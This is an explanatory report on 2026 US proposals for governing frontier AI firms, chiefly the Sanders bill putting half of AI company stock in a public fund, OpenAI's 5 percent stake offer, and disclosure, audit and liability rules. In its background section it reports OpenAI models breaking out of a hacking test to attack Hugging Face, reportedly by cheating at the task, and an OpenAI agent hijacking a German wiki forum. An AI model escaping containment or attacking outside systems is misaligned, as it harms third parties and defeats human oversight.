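# Equity stakes, taxes, disclosure and liability: US federal proposals for governing frontier AI firms

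## What the proposals are for and how a federal rule is made

Frontier AI firms develop the most capable AI models, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long computer tasks on their own. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2026 members of Congress, the Trump administration, campaign groups and the firms themselves put forward competing plans for how the US government should deal with them. Some plans would give the public shares or tax revenue. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, for example, would put half of AI company stock in a public fund. Others would require firms to disclose risks, let outsiders check their safety work, or pay for the harm their models cause. The plans address different complaints about the firms, so a plan that resolves one can leave the others unresolved.

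### The firms and their value

Each law or bill defines frontier AI firms by its own threshold, typically an amount of computing power or annual revenue, so there is no single legal list of them. Newsday (2026) applies the common label "frontier labs" to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX also develop large models, and some thresholds may cover them too.

Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO) on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At that day's closing price, it was worth $1.8 trillion, making it the seventh most valuable listed company in the world, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026). The same list valued Microsoft at $3.7 trillion, Google's parent company Alphabet at $3.3 trillion, Amazon at $2.8 trillion and SpaceX at $1.9 trillion. OpenAI was still private and had no market price, but Deutscher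 (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported in early November that investors were buying in at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

These figures are less precise than they look. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave a value half a trillion dollars lower than Bloomberg's for the same closing price of $97 a share. Bloomberg's number is "fully diluted", which means it includes shares that have not been issued yet but that employees and investors have a right to obtain, for instance through stock options. The lower number presumably leaves them out. A proposal to take a percentage of a company's stock therefore has to specify which shares it counts. The share price also moves quickly. It fell 8.5 percent the next day, and *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) put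 the fully diluted value at the end of the week at $1.6 trillion, which made 1 percent of Anthropic worth $16 billion.

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, which do little besides AI, Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising. A stake in Alphabet or a tax on its profits would therefore cover far more than AI.

### How the question reached Washington in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, then its most advanced model, and limited access to a small group of trusted partners such as large technology companies and banks. The model could apparently find flaws in the world's software that attackers could exploit as easily as defenders could repair. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives, according to Newsday. Anthropic had acted cautiously, but it had also decided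 by itself which organizations could start repairing their software first, a decision of national importance. By early June it had added another 150 organizations to the group. No federal statute required the company to hold the model back or to consult anyone.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models hacked the infrastructure around the test, broke out of it and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and it had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers saw the attack as the first real case of a long-feared loss of control over an AI system, although the immediate damage was limited.

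Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, did not accept that description. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had done what OpenAI asked and had simply cheated to get there. The disagreement matters less for governance than it might seem, because if Woodward is right, the weak points were the task people set and the barriers they built around it, and a rule can cover both.

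A second case came out in September. An OpenAI agent had hijacked the forum of a German wiki, and *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported that the company had kept quiet about it. On 16 September twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to the Senate's leaders. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), argued that the summer's incidents and several whistleblower accounts made it clear that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". That claim goes beyond what the known incidents show. They are good evidence that a leading developer failed to contain its own models and that outsiders depended on the company to learn what had happened, but a breach with limited damage is little evidence of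 how likely a catastrophe is.

Fear of job loss predates these events. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Such forecasts are contested, but they reflect a concern about how income is distributed. If software takes over work that people are now paid to do, income moves from wages to whoever owns the software, and most households own very little of it.

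The stock market listings show how much that ownership is worth. Anthropic's IPO was the largest on record, initially raising $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Dina reported that by the close of the offering, Anthropic had sold 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, and seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had bought another $26 billion of stock. The shares in the public offering were only about 6 percent of the fully diluted total. Two venture capital firms, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners, each held about $25 billion of stock at the offer price. OpenAI plans to list in 2027.

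When a company sells shares to the public, securities law requires it to publish its finances and the main risks to its business. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's prospectus that no outsider could have checked a few years earlier, including revenue of $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026 and a loss of $104 billion in the first nine months, much of it from a one-off charge. These disclosure rules protect investors, so a company has to disclose a danger to the public only so far as it matters to the value of its shares. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a different concern in an October letter to Amodei, writing that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system.

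Democrats then won control of both chambers of Congress for 2027, and investors expected closer scrutiny of AI, particularly of data center construction (The Straits Times, *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation*, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

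### Four jobs an instrument can do

A policy for governing frontier AI firms can share the gains from AI with the public, give the public control over what a firm does or information about it, deter harm, or compensate people who are harmed. Few policies do more than one or two of these things well, and much confusion comes from assuming that a policy does something it does not.

An equity stake, or part ownership of a company through its shares, mainly gives the public a portion of the company's gains. If a public fund owned 5 percent of a company that paid out $10 billion in dividends, the fund would receive $500 million. It would also profit if the shares rose in price, which matters more for young companies because they seldom pay dividends. A government can place such shares in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public budget or directly to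 citizens. Norway's fund, built from oil and gas revenue, supports the national budget, while Alaska's pays each eligible resident a yearly dividend.

Whether equity also gives the public control depends on voting rights. An ordinary share carries a claim on the company's money and a vote on its directors and on major decisions such as a merger. A company can separate these rights by issuing several classes of shares. Alphabet has one class with one vote per share, one with no votes, and one, held mostly by its founders, with ten votes per share. A government with a tenth of a company's equity in nonvoting shares would collect a tenth of any dividend but have no say in who runs the company. The same holding in voting shares would give it some influence, but a founder with a majority of the votes could still outvote it. Even a shareholder with a majority exerts control slowly, by electing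 directors, and does not normally make operational decisions such as whether an engineer may connect a test system to the internet.

A tax gives the government a share of a firm's gains without any ownership. The federal tax rate on corporate profits is 21 percent, so a firm with $10 billion of taxable profit owes $2.1 billion before credits and other adjustments. A firm that makes a loss owes nothing, and it can generally deduct the loss from part of its later profits. Anthropic's results illustrate how a tax on profit might raise little from a company worth more than a trillion dollars. A tax on revenue or computing power would raise money at once, but firms that are still making losses would have to pay it too.

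A disclosure rule informs the public by requiring a firm to publish or report its safety plans, test results or incidents. A simple version would require a firm to tell a federal agency within a few days when its model attacks an outside system. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have chosen when to reveal the episode with the German wiki. A disclosure rule alone does not make a firm change its plans, and it relies on the firm to describe its own conduct.

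An outside audit is meant to address that weakness by having a body the firm does not control check its safety claims or practices. If a company states that it tests every model for hacking ability before release, an auditor might inspect the test records and repeat some of the tests. An audit's usefulness depends on how much access the auditor has and who picks the auditor. Ortutay reported that Amodei proposed placing evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies, and the signatories of the September letter wanted audits to be mandatory and independent.

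Information provides control only when someone has the power to act on it. Pre-release review lets the government access or test a model before the public can use it. This review is another source of information if officials may only examine the model and give advice, but it gives the government direct control over the release if they may also refuse permission. Neither an audit report nor a block of nonvoting shares gives the government that control.

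Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. It compensates victims, and the prospect of paying gives firms a reason to be careful. Suppose that a company in Hugging Face's position sued a developer for the cost of repairing its systems. Under negligence, the developer would have to pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care, so the court would examine how it had isolated the test and monitored the models. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay however careful it had been, as long as the victim showed that the models caused the damage. Negligence is easier on firms and harder on victims, who must prove what happened inside a company they cannot see into. Some proposals set out a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, which a regulator can enforce before anyone is hurt if the statute allows it. Both kinds of liability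 become less effective as the harm grows, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns.

In return for accepting federal rules, firms usually ask for a safe harbor and preemption. A safe harbor protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions, such as passing an audit. It can draw firms into a scheme they would otherwise resist, but if the conditions are easy, it removes the incentive to do more than they require. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can write a federal rule as a floor, which lets states add stricter duties, or as a ceiling, which cancels those duties. Firms tend to prefer one national rule to fifty state rules. In their letter, the twenty organizations asked for a floor, and ARI and its co-signatories warned the Senate against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

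### The routes to a federal rule

A statute binds companies whether or not they agree to it. It begins as a bill, which the House or the Senate refers to a committee responsible for the subject. The committee can hold hearings, amend the text and send it to the full chamber, or it can do nothing, which is how most bills end. The House can pass a bill by a simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can prolong the debate, and ending it takes 60 of the 100 votes. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it, and they can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A statute often leaves the details to an agency, whose regulations also bind companies.

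Congress has ways around the 60-vote hurdle. It can pass certain budget measures by simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, but Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A tax on AI firms could pass this way, but a disclosure rule or a new standard of liability almost certainly could not. Members also attach measures to bills that Congress has to pass, such as the yearly defense authorization. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them and start again from the committee stage.

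Unanimous consent is a quick way for the Senate to pass a bill without a recorded vote. A senator asks the chamber to pass the bill, and it passes unless a single senator objects. The Senate handles a lot of uncontroversial business this way. When a bill is disputed, the request mostly serves to make an opponent object in public. A bill that passes the Senate this way still needs approval from the House and the president.

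An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can impose duties on a private company only where an existing statute gives the president that power. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up government vetting of the most advanced AI models for up to 30 days before release. Developers can choose whether to take part, but they could still come under pressure. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, welcomed the order as a step in the right direction but told Newsday that it gave the director of the National Security Agency so much discretion that the government could use the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Orders are also easy to undo. Trump repealed many of President Biden's AI measures within hours of returning to office in 2025, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat,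 said the administration was now redoing what it had "hastily dismantled".

A voluntary commitment is a promise by the firm, like Anthropic's decision to delay its training run or the September 2026 accord on reviews and audits under the White House. It can take effect in a day, without a vote in Congress, and the firm can usually withdraw it just as quickly. Breaking one carries some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives consumers about its practices, and investors in a listed company can sue over false statements that affected the share price. These remedies don't force the firm to keep the promise in future, and they don't apply to competitors that never made it. A firm or government that wants the promise to be binding can put its terms into a contract, which a court can enforce against the parties that signed.

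## The Sanders bill to put half of AI company stock in a public fund

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act as S. 4825 on 18 June 2026. The bill would transfer half the stock of every large AI company to a federal fund, at no cost to the government. Sanders wants the fund to send money to the public and give the public a vote on what the companies do. The 50 percent stake is ten times the 5 percent that OpenAI has offered.

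### A tax paid in shares

The bill would impose what it calls a tax, which a company would pay in its own stock rather than in cash. Under the text Sanders released, the company would issue enough new shares to the Treasury to give it 50 percent of the resulting total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would carry half its former claim on profits and half its former voting power.

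If a company has several classes of shares, the Treasury would receive half of each. At Alphabet, that would include shares with ten votes each, most of which the founders hold, so the Treasury would get half the votes as well as half the equity.

The tax is only partly "one-time", as Sanders describes it, because whenever a company issued more stock later, it would have to issue an equal number of shares to the government. If an employee turned stock options into 1,000 shares, the fund would receive another 1,000. This rule deals with the gap between existing and "fully diluted" shares, because the government would get its half of the potential shares when they were issued. It would also make selling stock an expensive way to raise capital. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion, already half public, sells $10 billion of new shares to investors at a fair price. After the matching issue, the public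 stake rises from $50 billion to $55 billion and the earlier private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. Those owners have in effect paid a 50 percent charge on the money raised, which gives them a strong reason to borrow instead.

The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, or $200 million every two days or so, and the tax would reach companies far beyond the frontier. The bill counts four activities as AI business: running AI data centers, making the chips and computers that go into them, advanced robotics, and developing or selling models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) named Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among the targets, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders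 unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) added Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. The tax would not phase in, so a company whose annual AI sales rose from $199 million to $201 million would go from owing nothing to owing half its stock.

Many of these companies also have other businesses, and the bill would require them to move their AI business into a separate company within 90 days of enactment. The separate company could not run a non-AI business, own shares in one, share directors with one or enter a joint venture with one. Alphabet would have to separate its AI models and data centers from its search engine, which depends on both. Axios compared this to separating online from offline business in 1998, a distinction that soon blurred. Large corporate spin-offs often take a year or more, but the tax would be due at the 90-day deadline even if the company had not finished separating.

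A company that underpaid would owe 60 percent of its stock instead of 50. Businesses that buy more than about $25 million of AI products or services a year would have to report the seller, to help the Internal Revenue Service find companies that should be paying.

### Who would cast the votes

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, housed in the Treasury, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. No more than four could belong to the same party. One seat would go to a representative of labor, and others to people with experience in AI, privacy, running large funds, and public safety or national security. Members could not own AI stock or have worked for an affected company in the previous two years, and they could not take a job at one for five years after leaving. The president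 could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists of candidates for four seats, and the Speaker of the House would draw up those for the other three. For five of the seats, they would have to consult senior members of both parties. Sanders's summary of the bill describes the lists as bipartisan, but when one party controls both chambers, as the Democrats will in 2027, its leaders would write every list.

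The commission would also use its shares to put as many directors as it can on each company's board. Directors normally owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but the commission's directors would have to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the company's financial interests. Nobody could sue them for doing so. The commission would have to publish its votes at least quarterly.

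With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needs a majority of shareholders, but it could not pass anything if every other shareholder voted against it. In practice it would often win, because many private shareholders never vote.

### Whether the fund could pay $1,000 a person

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and proposes to pay out 5 percent of its value each year. That comes to $350 billion a year, or slightly more than $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans.

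If half the companies' stock is worth $7 trillion, the companies must be worth $14 trillion together. At their November valuations of $1.6 trillion and $1.25 trillion, half of Anthropic and OpenAI comes to about $1.4 trillion, or a fifth of the fund. The rest would have to come from chipmakers such as Nvidia and from the AI arms of companies like Microsoft and Alphabet, though those arms have no market price of their own. Reason also objected that the bill itself would lower these valuations. If they fell by 30 percent, the payment would drop to about $700.

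Turning the shares into cash is harder. A fund that holds only stock gets cash from dividends or from selling shares, and under the bill, no payout "shall require the sale" of shares. This wording stops a payout from forcing a sale but does not clearly stop the commission from choosing one, though Axios read it as a ban on selling. The bill follows a proposal by two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who wrote in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the public could regularly sell some of its shares to raise money.

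If the fund never sells its shares, its income has to come from dividends. A company cannot pay dividends to the government alone, because every share of the same class receives the same amount. To pay $350 billion a year to the public half, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. All the companies in the S&P 500 together paid roughly $630 billion in dividends in 2024. Anthropic is still making large losses. When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the AI companies continued to make no profit, he answered "We will see what happens", according to Munis (2026), in *Make AI work for ordinary people*. He added that Americans could not lose money on stock they had not bought, which is true of the purchase price, but the fund would still need dividends. A young company that paid out 5 percent of its value each year would have to replace money it needed for chips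 and data centers, and if it sold stock to do so, it would face the 50 percent charge on new shares.

Selling shares would raise the cash the fund needs but reduce its control over the companies. The fund would have to find buyers for $350 billion of shares a year, nearly four times what Anthropic sold in the largest IPO on record. If it sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its stake in the companies would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent after a decade, although rising share prices might maintain the value of the holding. *Sharing the Algorithm*, the original law review article by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, proposed that the fund keep its shares and borrow against them. The fund would then keep its votes but still need cash to pay the interest.

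Even with cash in the fund, Congress would have to vote each year to pay for the checks, because the text only authorizes it to spend the 5 percent. It could instead put some or all of that money into health care, education or housing.

Sanders points to Alaska and Norway as precedents. Both put cash from oil into a fund that bought a broad mix of assets. Norway's fund invests only abroad and holds small stakes in thousands of companies. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of it a year, roughly the return it expects after inflation. Alaska draws about 5 percent of its fund's multi-year average value each year. Either fund can raise money by selling small amounts of many assets, and a slump in one industry does limited damage. The Sanders fund, by contrast, would hold only a half stake in each company in a single industry.

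Alaska's experience also suggests that the checks could be smaller than the size of the fund implies. According to the bill's findings, the state's dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's summary lists Alaska's fund at $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident, while he projects about $20,000 per American for the national fund. A $1,000 dividend takes only about a sixth of a 5 percent draw on Alaska's fund. Most of the rest supports the state budget, and the national checks would also have to compete with public services for money.

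### The case for public ownership

Sanders mainly argues that AI is a public resource, so the public should share in the wealth it generates. The bill's findings say AI draws its value from humanity's books, art, code, conversations and research, and they accuse a few owners of having "essentially stolen" this work. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a legal blog post published before the bill text, replied that nearly every product, including houses, cars and refrigerators, builds on knowledge other people accumulated. It also argued that if AI companies used protected work illegally, the people they wronged can sue for damages, and that giving the companies' shares to the government would not compensate them.

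Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer the point about lawsuits by noting that most training data consists of ordinary posts and comments on open websites. The writers never registered a copyright and could not realistically bring a claim, but a payment to everyone would reach them. This is a good reason to prefer a general payment to individual damages, but it does not justify setting the public's share at half, or limiting the payment to Americans when people all over the world wrote the material.

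The other argument concerns risk. Sen. Bernie Sanders warned in his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that AI threatens jobs, privacy and mental health, and said the public must be able to "slow it down". If AI moves income from workers to shareholders, a public stake moves some of it back, and moves more as the companies' gains grow. The stake would also give the public votes to block harmful decisions. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that owners have advantages over regulators because they see inside the company and can act before harm occurs.

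A director could demand to know how a company isolates its riskiest tests, and a board could refuse to fund a project, but many dangerous decisions never reach a board. OpenAI's models broke out of a test that its staff had set up, and shareholders would not have voted on that test beforehand. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* also notes that Norway's holdings in oil companies do not seem to have steered those companies toward environmental goals. The comparison is loose because Norway's fund holds small stakes, while the commission would have half the votes.

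A more serious difficulty is that voting for caution could shrink the checks people receive, and the commissioners would have to defend the smaller payments. If the commission held back a product and the fund lost a tenth of its value, the yearly payout would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 a person. Companies routinely bear the cost of safety rules and remain profitable, so Reason overstates the problem when it calls the plan self-contradictory on the grounds that a business acting against its financial interests can hardly stay profitable.

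Sanders does not seem to think shareholder votes are enough. In June he told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that the bill was the best he could do "at the moment". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that in September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed legal restrictions that would not depend on public ownership of shares. Their proposal would ban superintelligence outright, pause the most advanced development until new rules were in place, and require federal approval before companies deploy advanced systems.

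### Investment, flight and political control

Investors would put less money into companies that might have to give up half their stock, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede. They call any forecast speculative but think the returns on AI would remain attractive enough despite the tax. However, they were judging a milder plan than the bill, since they did "not envision a controlling interest". They recommended a rate that balances public voice and compensation against lost investment, and Sanders has published no such calculation for 50 percent.

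Axios asked who would bear the loss. Retirement accounts and public pension funds own AI stock, so the dilution would fall partly on the people the bill is meant to help. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that it would fall mainly on those most able to pay. They are probably right, because wealthy households own most stock and the payments would be equal, but a worker with a large pension who got no check from Congress would lose.

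Analysts told The Center Square that the tax would drive AI companies offshore. To prevent this, the bill would treat a foreign company that took over an affected American one as American for tax purposes if the American company's former shareholders owned more than half of the buyer. The same would apply if its managers stayed mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income did too. A buyer with substantial business in its new home country would be exempt from these rules. The rules would stop a company from avoiding the tax by moving its legal home abroad only on paper, but they would not stop a founder from starting the next company in Toronto or London, or an investor from backing one already there.

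Several critics object to political control. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that the plan would give Democrats the control over corporate boardrooms they have long wanted, while The Volokh Conspiracy asked progressives whether they want Trump, or someone like him, to run the AI industry. Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that the commission resembles the Federal Reserve, with fixed terms and members from both parties, and that the likely alternative is private dealmaking between companies and the White House. But commissioners would have less protection than the comparison implies, because the Supreme Court has cut back Congress's power to shield agency heads from dismissal since 2020. A president who could fire commissioners at will would gain influence over half the votes in every large AI company.

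One owner across an entire industry could also weaken competition. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rival companies' conduct, but American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that this ban would probably be unenforceable because directors at every company must pursue the same goals. If the directors all voted to slow releases for public safety, a court would struggle to tell whether they had coordinated or had each followed the same mandate.

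A public stake also gives officials a reason to rescue a collapsing AI company, or to avoid strict rules that would lower AI share prices, once voters expect a yearly check. Schneier on Security argues that dependence on oil companies has held the Norwegian government back from climate action, and recommends taxing AI and regulating it separately. The bill forbids using fund money to save an insolvent company, but Congress could still lend to one from the general budget, as the government did with banks and carmakers in 2008. The ban also doesn't prevent lenient regulation.

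### Whether Congress may tax in shares

The Constitution requires Congress to apportion any "direct" tax among the states by population. A state with 3 percent of the people would have to provide 3 percent of the revenue, however many AI companies or shareholders it had. A uniform 50 percent tax on AI stock could not meet that condition. In an article summarized by TaxProf Blog, David Schizer and Steven Calabresi conclude that a tax on wealth is direct.

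Excise taxes, which fall on activities such as selling fuel, are exempt from the apportionment requirement. The bill therefore labels its levy an excise on "systemically important AI activity", but the label may not be enough to exempt it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that their own tax could qualify as an excise but would likely resemble a property tax in economic effect. Glogower (2024) argues for a narrow reading of apportionment, which would help the bill, but would also limit the taxing power based on who pays and how severe the burden is. A tax that takes half the stock of a few dozen companies might not survive those limits.

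The Supreme Court has not settled whether Congress may tax unrealized gains without apportioning the tax among the states. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), it upheld the tax at issue on narrower grounds. *The Constitution and Public Finance* (2026), the foreword to a law review symposium, revisits that case. The Sanders bill has no fallback in case the Court requires apportionment. In *Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*, Brooks and Gamage suggest that Congress include a provision that would then convert a tax into an apportioned one, with rebates to poorer states.

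The Fifth Amendment raises a separate problem because it forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that the bill is clearly a taking, since stock is property and the bill would take half of it. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, the Supreme Court found a taking even though New York had only made a building owner give up a small amount of roof space for a cable box. The Volokh Conspiracy also argues that calling the seizure a tax would not change this, because the government could otherwise take a house and call that a tax.

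Bearer-Friend and Polcz start from the power to tax, which lets Congress collect property for the general welfare without paying for it. A tax doesn't have to be paid in money. In *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster businesses paid in shells. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that issuing new shares dilutes existing shares but doesn't confiscate them. They see the biggest obstacle in earlier case law, which treats a demand for interchangeable assets, such as money, as a tax and a demand for one specific asset as a taking. Traders treat listed stock almost like cash, but no court has ruled on whether it counts as interchangeable.

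That argument is weaker for the bill than for a small stake. Shares in OpenAI have no public market, and a block with half the votes in a company has value that cash cannot replace. But the tax would apply to every company above a threshold, and the proceeds would go to the public at large. Glogower lists both features as marks of a tax. If a court found a taking, the government would owe the shareholders fair market value, which is $7 trillion by Sanders's estimate, about as much as the federal government spends in a year.

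### Where the bill stands

Munis reported that Sanders had no cosponsors on the day he introduced the bill, although he had discussed it with other senators. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law in a Republican Congress. Neither chamber had passed it by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends. If Sanders reintroduces it in the new Democratic Congress, the tax might qualify for reconciliation, but the order to break up companies and the special duties for directors probably would not. President Trump could still veto any version.

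## A negotiated government stake: OpenAI's offer and the Trump administration

OpenAI has suggested that companies agree to hand over a much smaller public share than the Sanders bill would take. In early July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its stock, under a plan in which every leading American AI developer would do the same. President Trump has spoken favorably of the general idea. But by early December, neither he nor OpenAI had announced a deal, and no other leading developer had publicly agreed to join.

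### From a policy paper to an offer

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once favored a far bigger plan, which Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Companies above a certain valuation would be taxed 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares to a public fund. If the fund kept those shares, it would own about 5 percent of each company after two years and 22 percent after ten. According to Dlouhy and Hordern, in *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*, Altman took a voluntary version to the Trump administration in early 2025, suggesting that OpenAI and other AI companies donate stock to start a fund.

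OpenAI made the idea public in April 2026 in a policy paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". The paper proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no stocks. The fund would buy a broad mix of long-term assets in AI companies and businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper did not promise any OpenAI stock, and left policymakers and companies to work out who would provide the initial money. OpenAI's web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

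Sanders announced his 50 percent plan at the start of June. Altman met him on Capitol Hill on 3 June, a private overture that Cappelletti and Kim (2026) called perhaps surprising. Two days later, Trump told reporters aboard Air Force One that the companies could give "pieces" to the American public, which would become their partner. "And it would make them rich," he said. According to the Miami Herald, he predicted the following week that the companies would agree to give something back and said he would soon meet "the top 12 or 15 executives".

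The administration had not decided how to structure the stakes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, according to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026). By 17 June, the meeting with executives had still not taken place.

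Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* summarized the July report, which said that under the offer each developer would contribute 5 percent of its equity to a fund modeled on Alaska's, and that Altman had raised the idea with Trump, Lutnick and Bessent. A person familiar with the talks described them as very preliminary in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

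### The other companies and the state of the talks

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House, according to a Reuters source cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic does support some of the same aims. In a June policy paper, it backed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments before AI changes their incomes, with priority for workers whose jobs are most exposed. It also raised the possibility of a sovereign wealth fund, but neither proposal committed the company to giving up shares.

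Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea in June, and Google gave no sign of taking part. One AI lobbyist told Mueller that even the companies that praised the idea would not seriously pursue it. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, argued for paying the public directly instead of having the government hold shares, according to Digital Today. Some Republicans in Congress also had doubts. Senator Cynthia Lummis called the proposal a "head-scratcher", and Senator John Kennedy said he trusted the heads of AI companies "like I trust the rest-stop bathroom".

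In an interview that TIME published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalizing the AI companies, but when asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) noted that both Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a stake. Trump's offhand answer is weak evidence that serious negotiations were under way.

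Meanwhile, stock began to reach the public by another route, donations to Trump Accounts. On 20 November, Bessent said that one of Anthropic's seven co-founders planned a large donation to the accounts, but he did not name the donor or the amount (EconoTimes, *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation*, 2026). Five days later, SpaceX pledged one of its shares to every active account, and Musk promised to match it from his own holdings (Sinkewicz, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*, 2026). SpaceX, which develops large AI models, has thus promised stock to millions of American children, and the government will own none of it.

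### Who would hold the shares and pay the public

OpenAI could create the government's shares by issuing about 5.3 new shares for every 100 existing ones, which would leave the government with 5 percent of the new total and existing owners with 95 percent. Existing owners could instead donate some of their own shares, in which case only the donors would bear the cost.

Under Lutnick's approach, a public fund would hold the stock for everyone. Trump had ordered his officials in February 2025 to plan a sovereign wealth fund, according to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026), but they dropped the broader project that year because of concerns about the national debt. A government that runs a deficit has to borrow to buy assets for such a fund. Donated shares would avoid that borrowing, which may explain why the idea came back.

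Under Bessent's approach, individual children would own the investments. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each child born between 2025 and 2028 (Revell, 2026, *Trump Accounts explained*), and relatives, employers and charities can add to it. The accounts held more than $9 billion by 1 December (The White House, 2026, *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion*). They are already running, so they would be quicker to use than a new fund. But a child generally can't withdraw the money before turning 18, and adults can't have an account, so a truck driver who lost work to AI at 50 would get nothing.

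Either arrangement would share the Sanders fund's cash problem. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller that he expected no normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time and asked what an equity share would even mean in that case.

### What the law allows

The government got its shares in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 by converting grants that Congress had approved under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Congress has approved no comparable grants for AI developers. Buying 5 percent of OpenAI at the November valuation would cost the government $62.5 billion, about seven times what it put into Intel.

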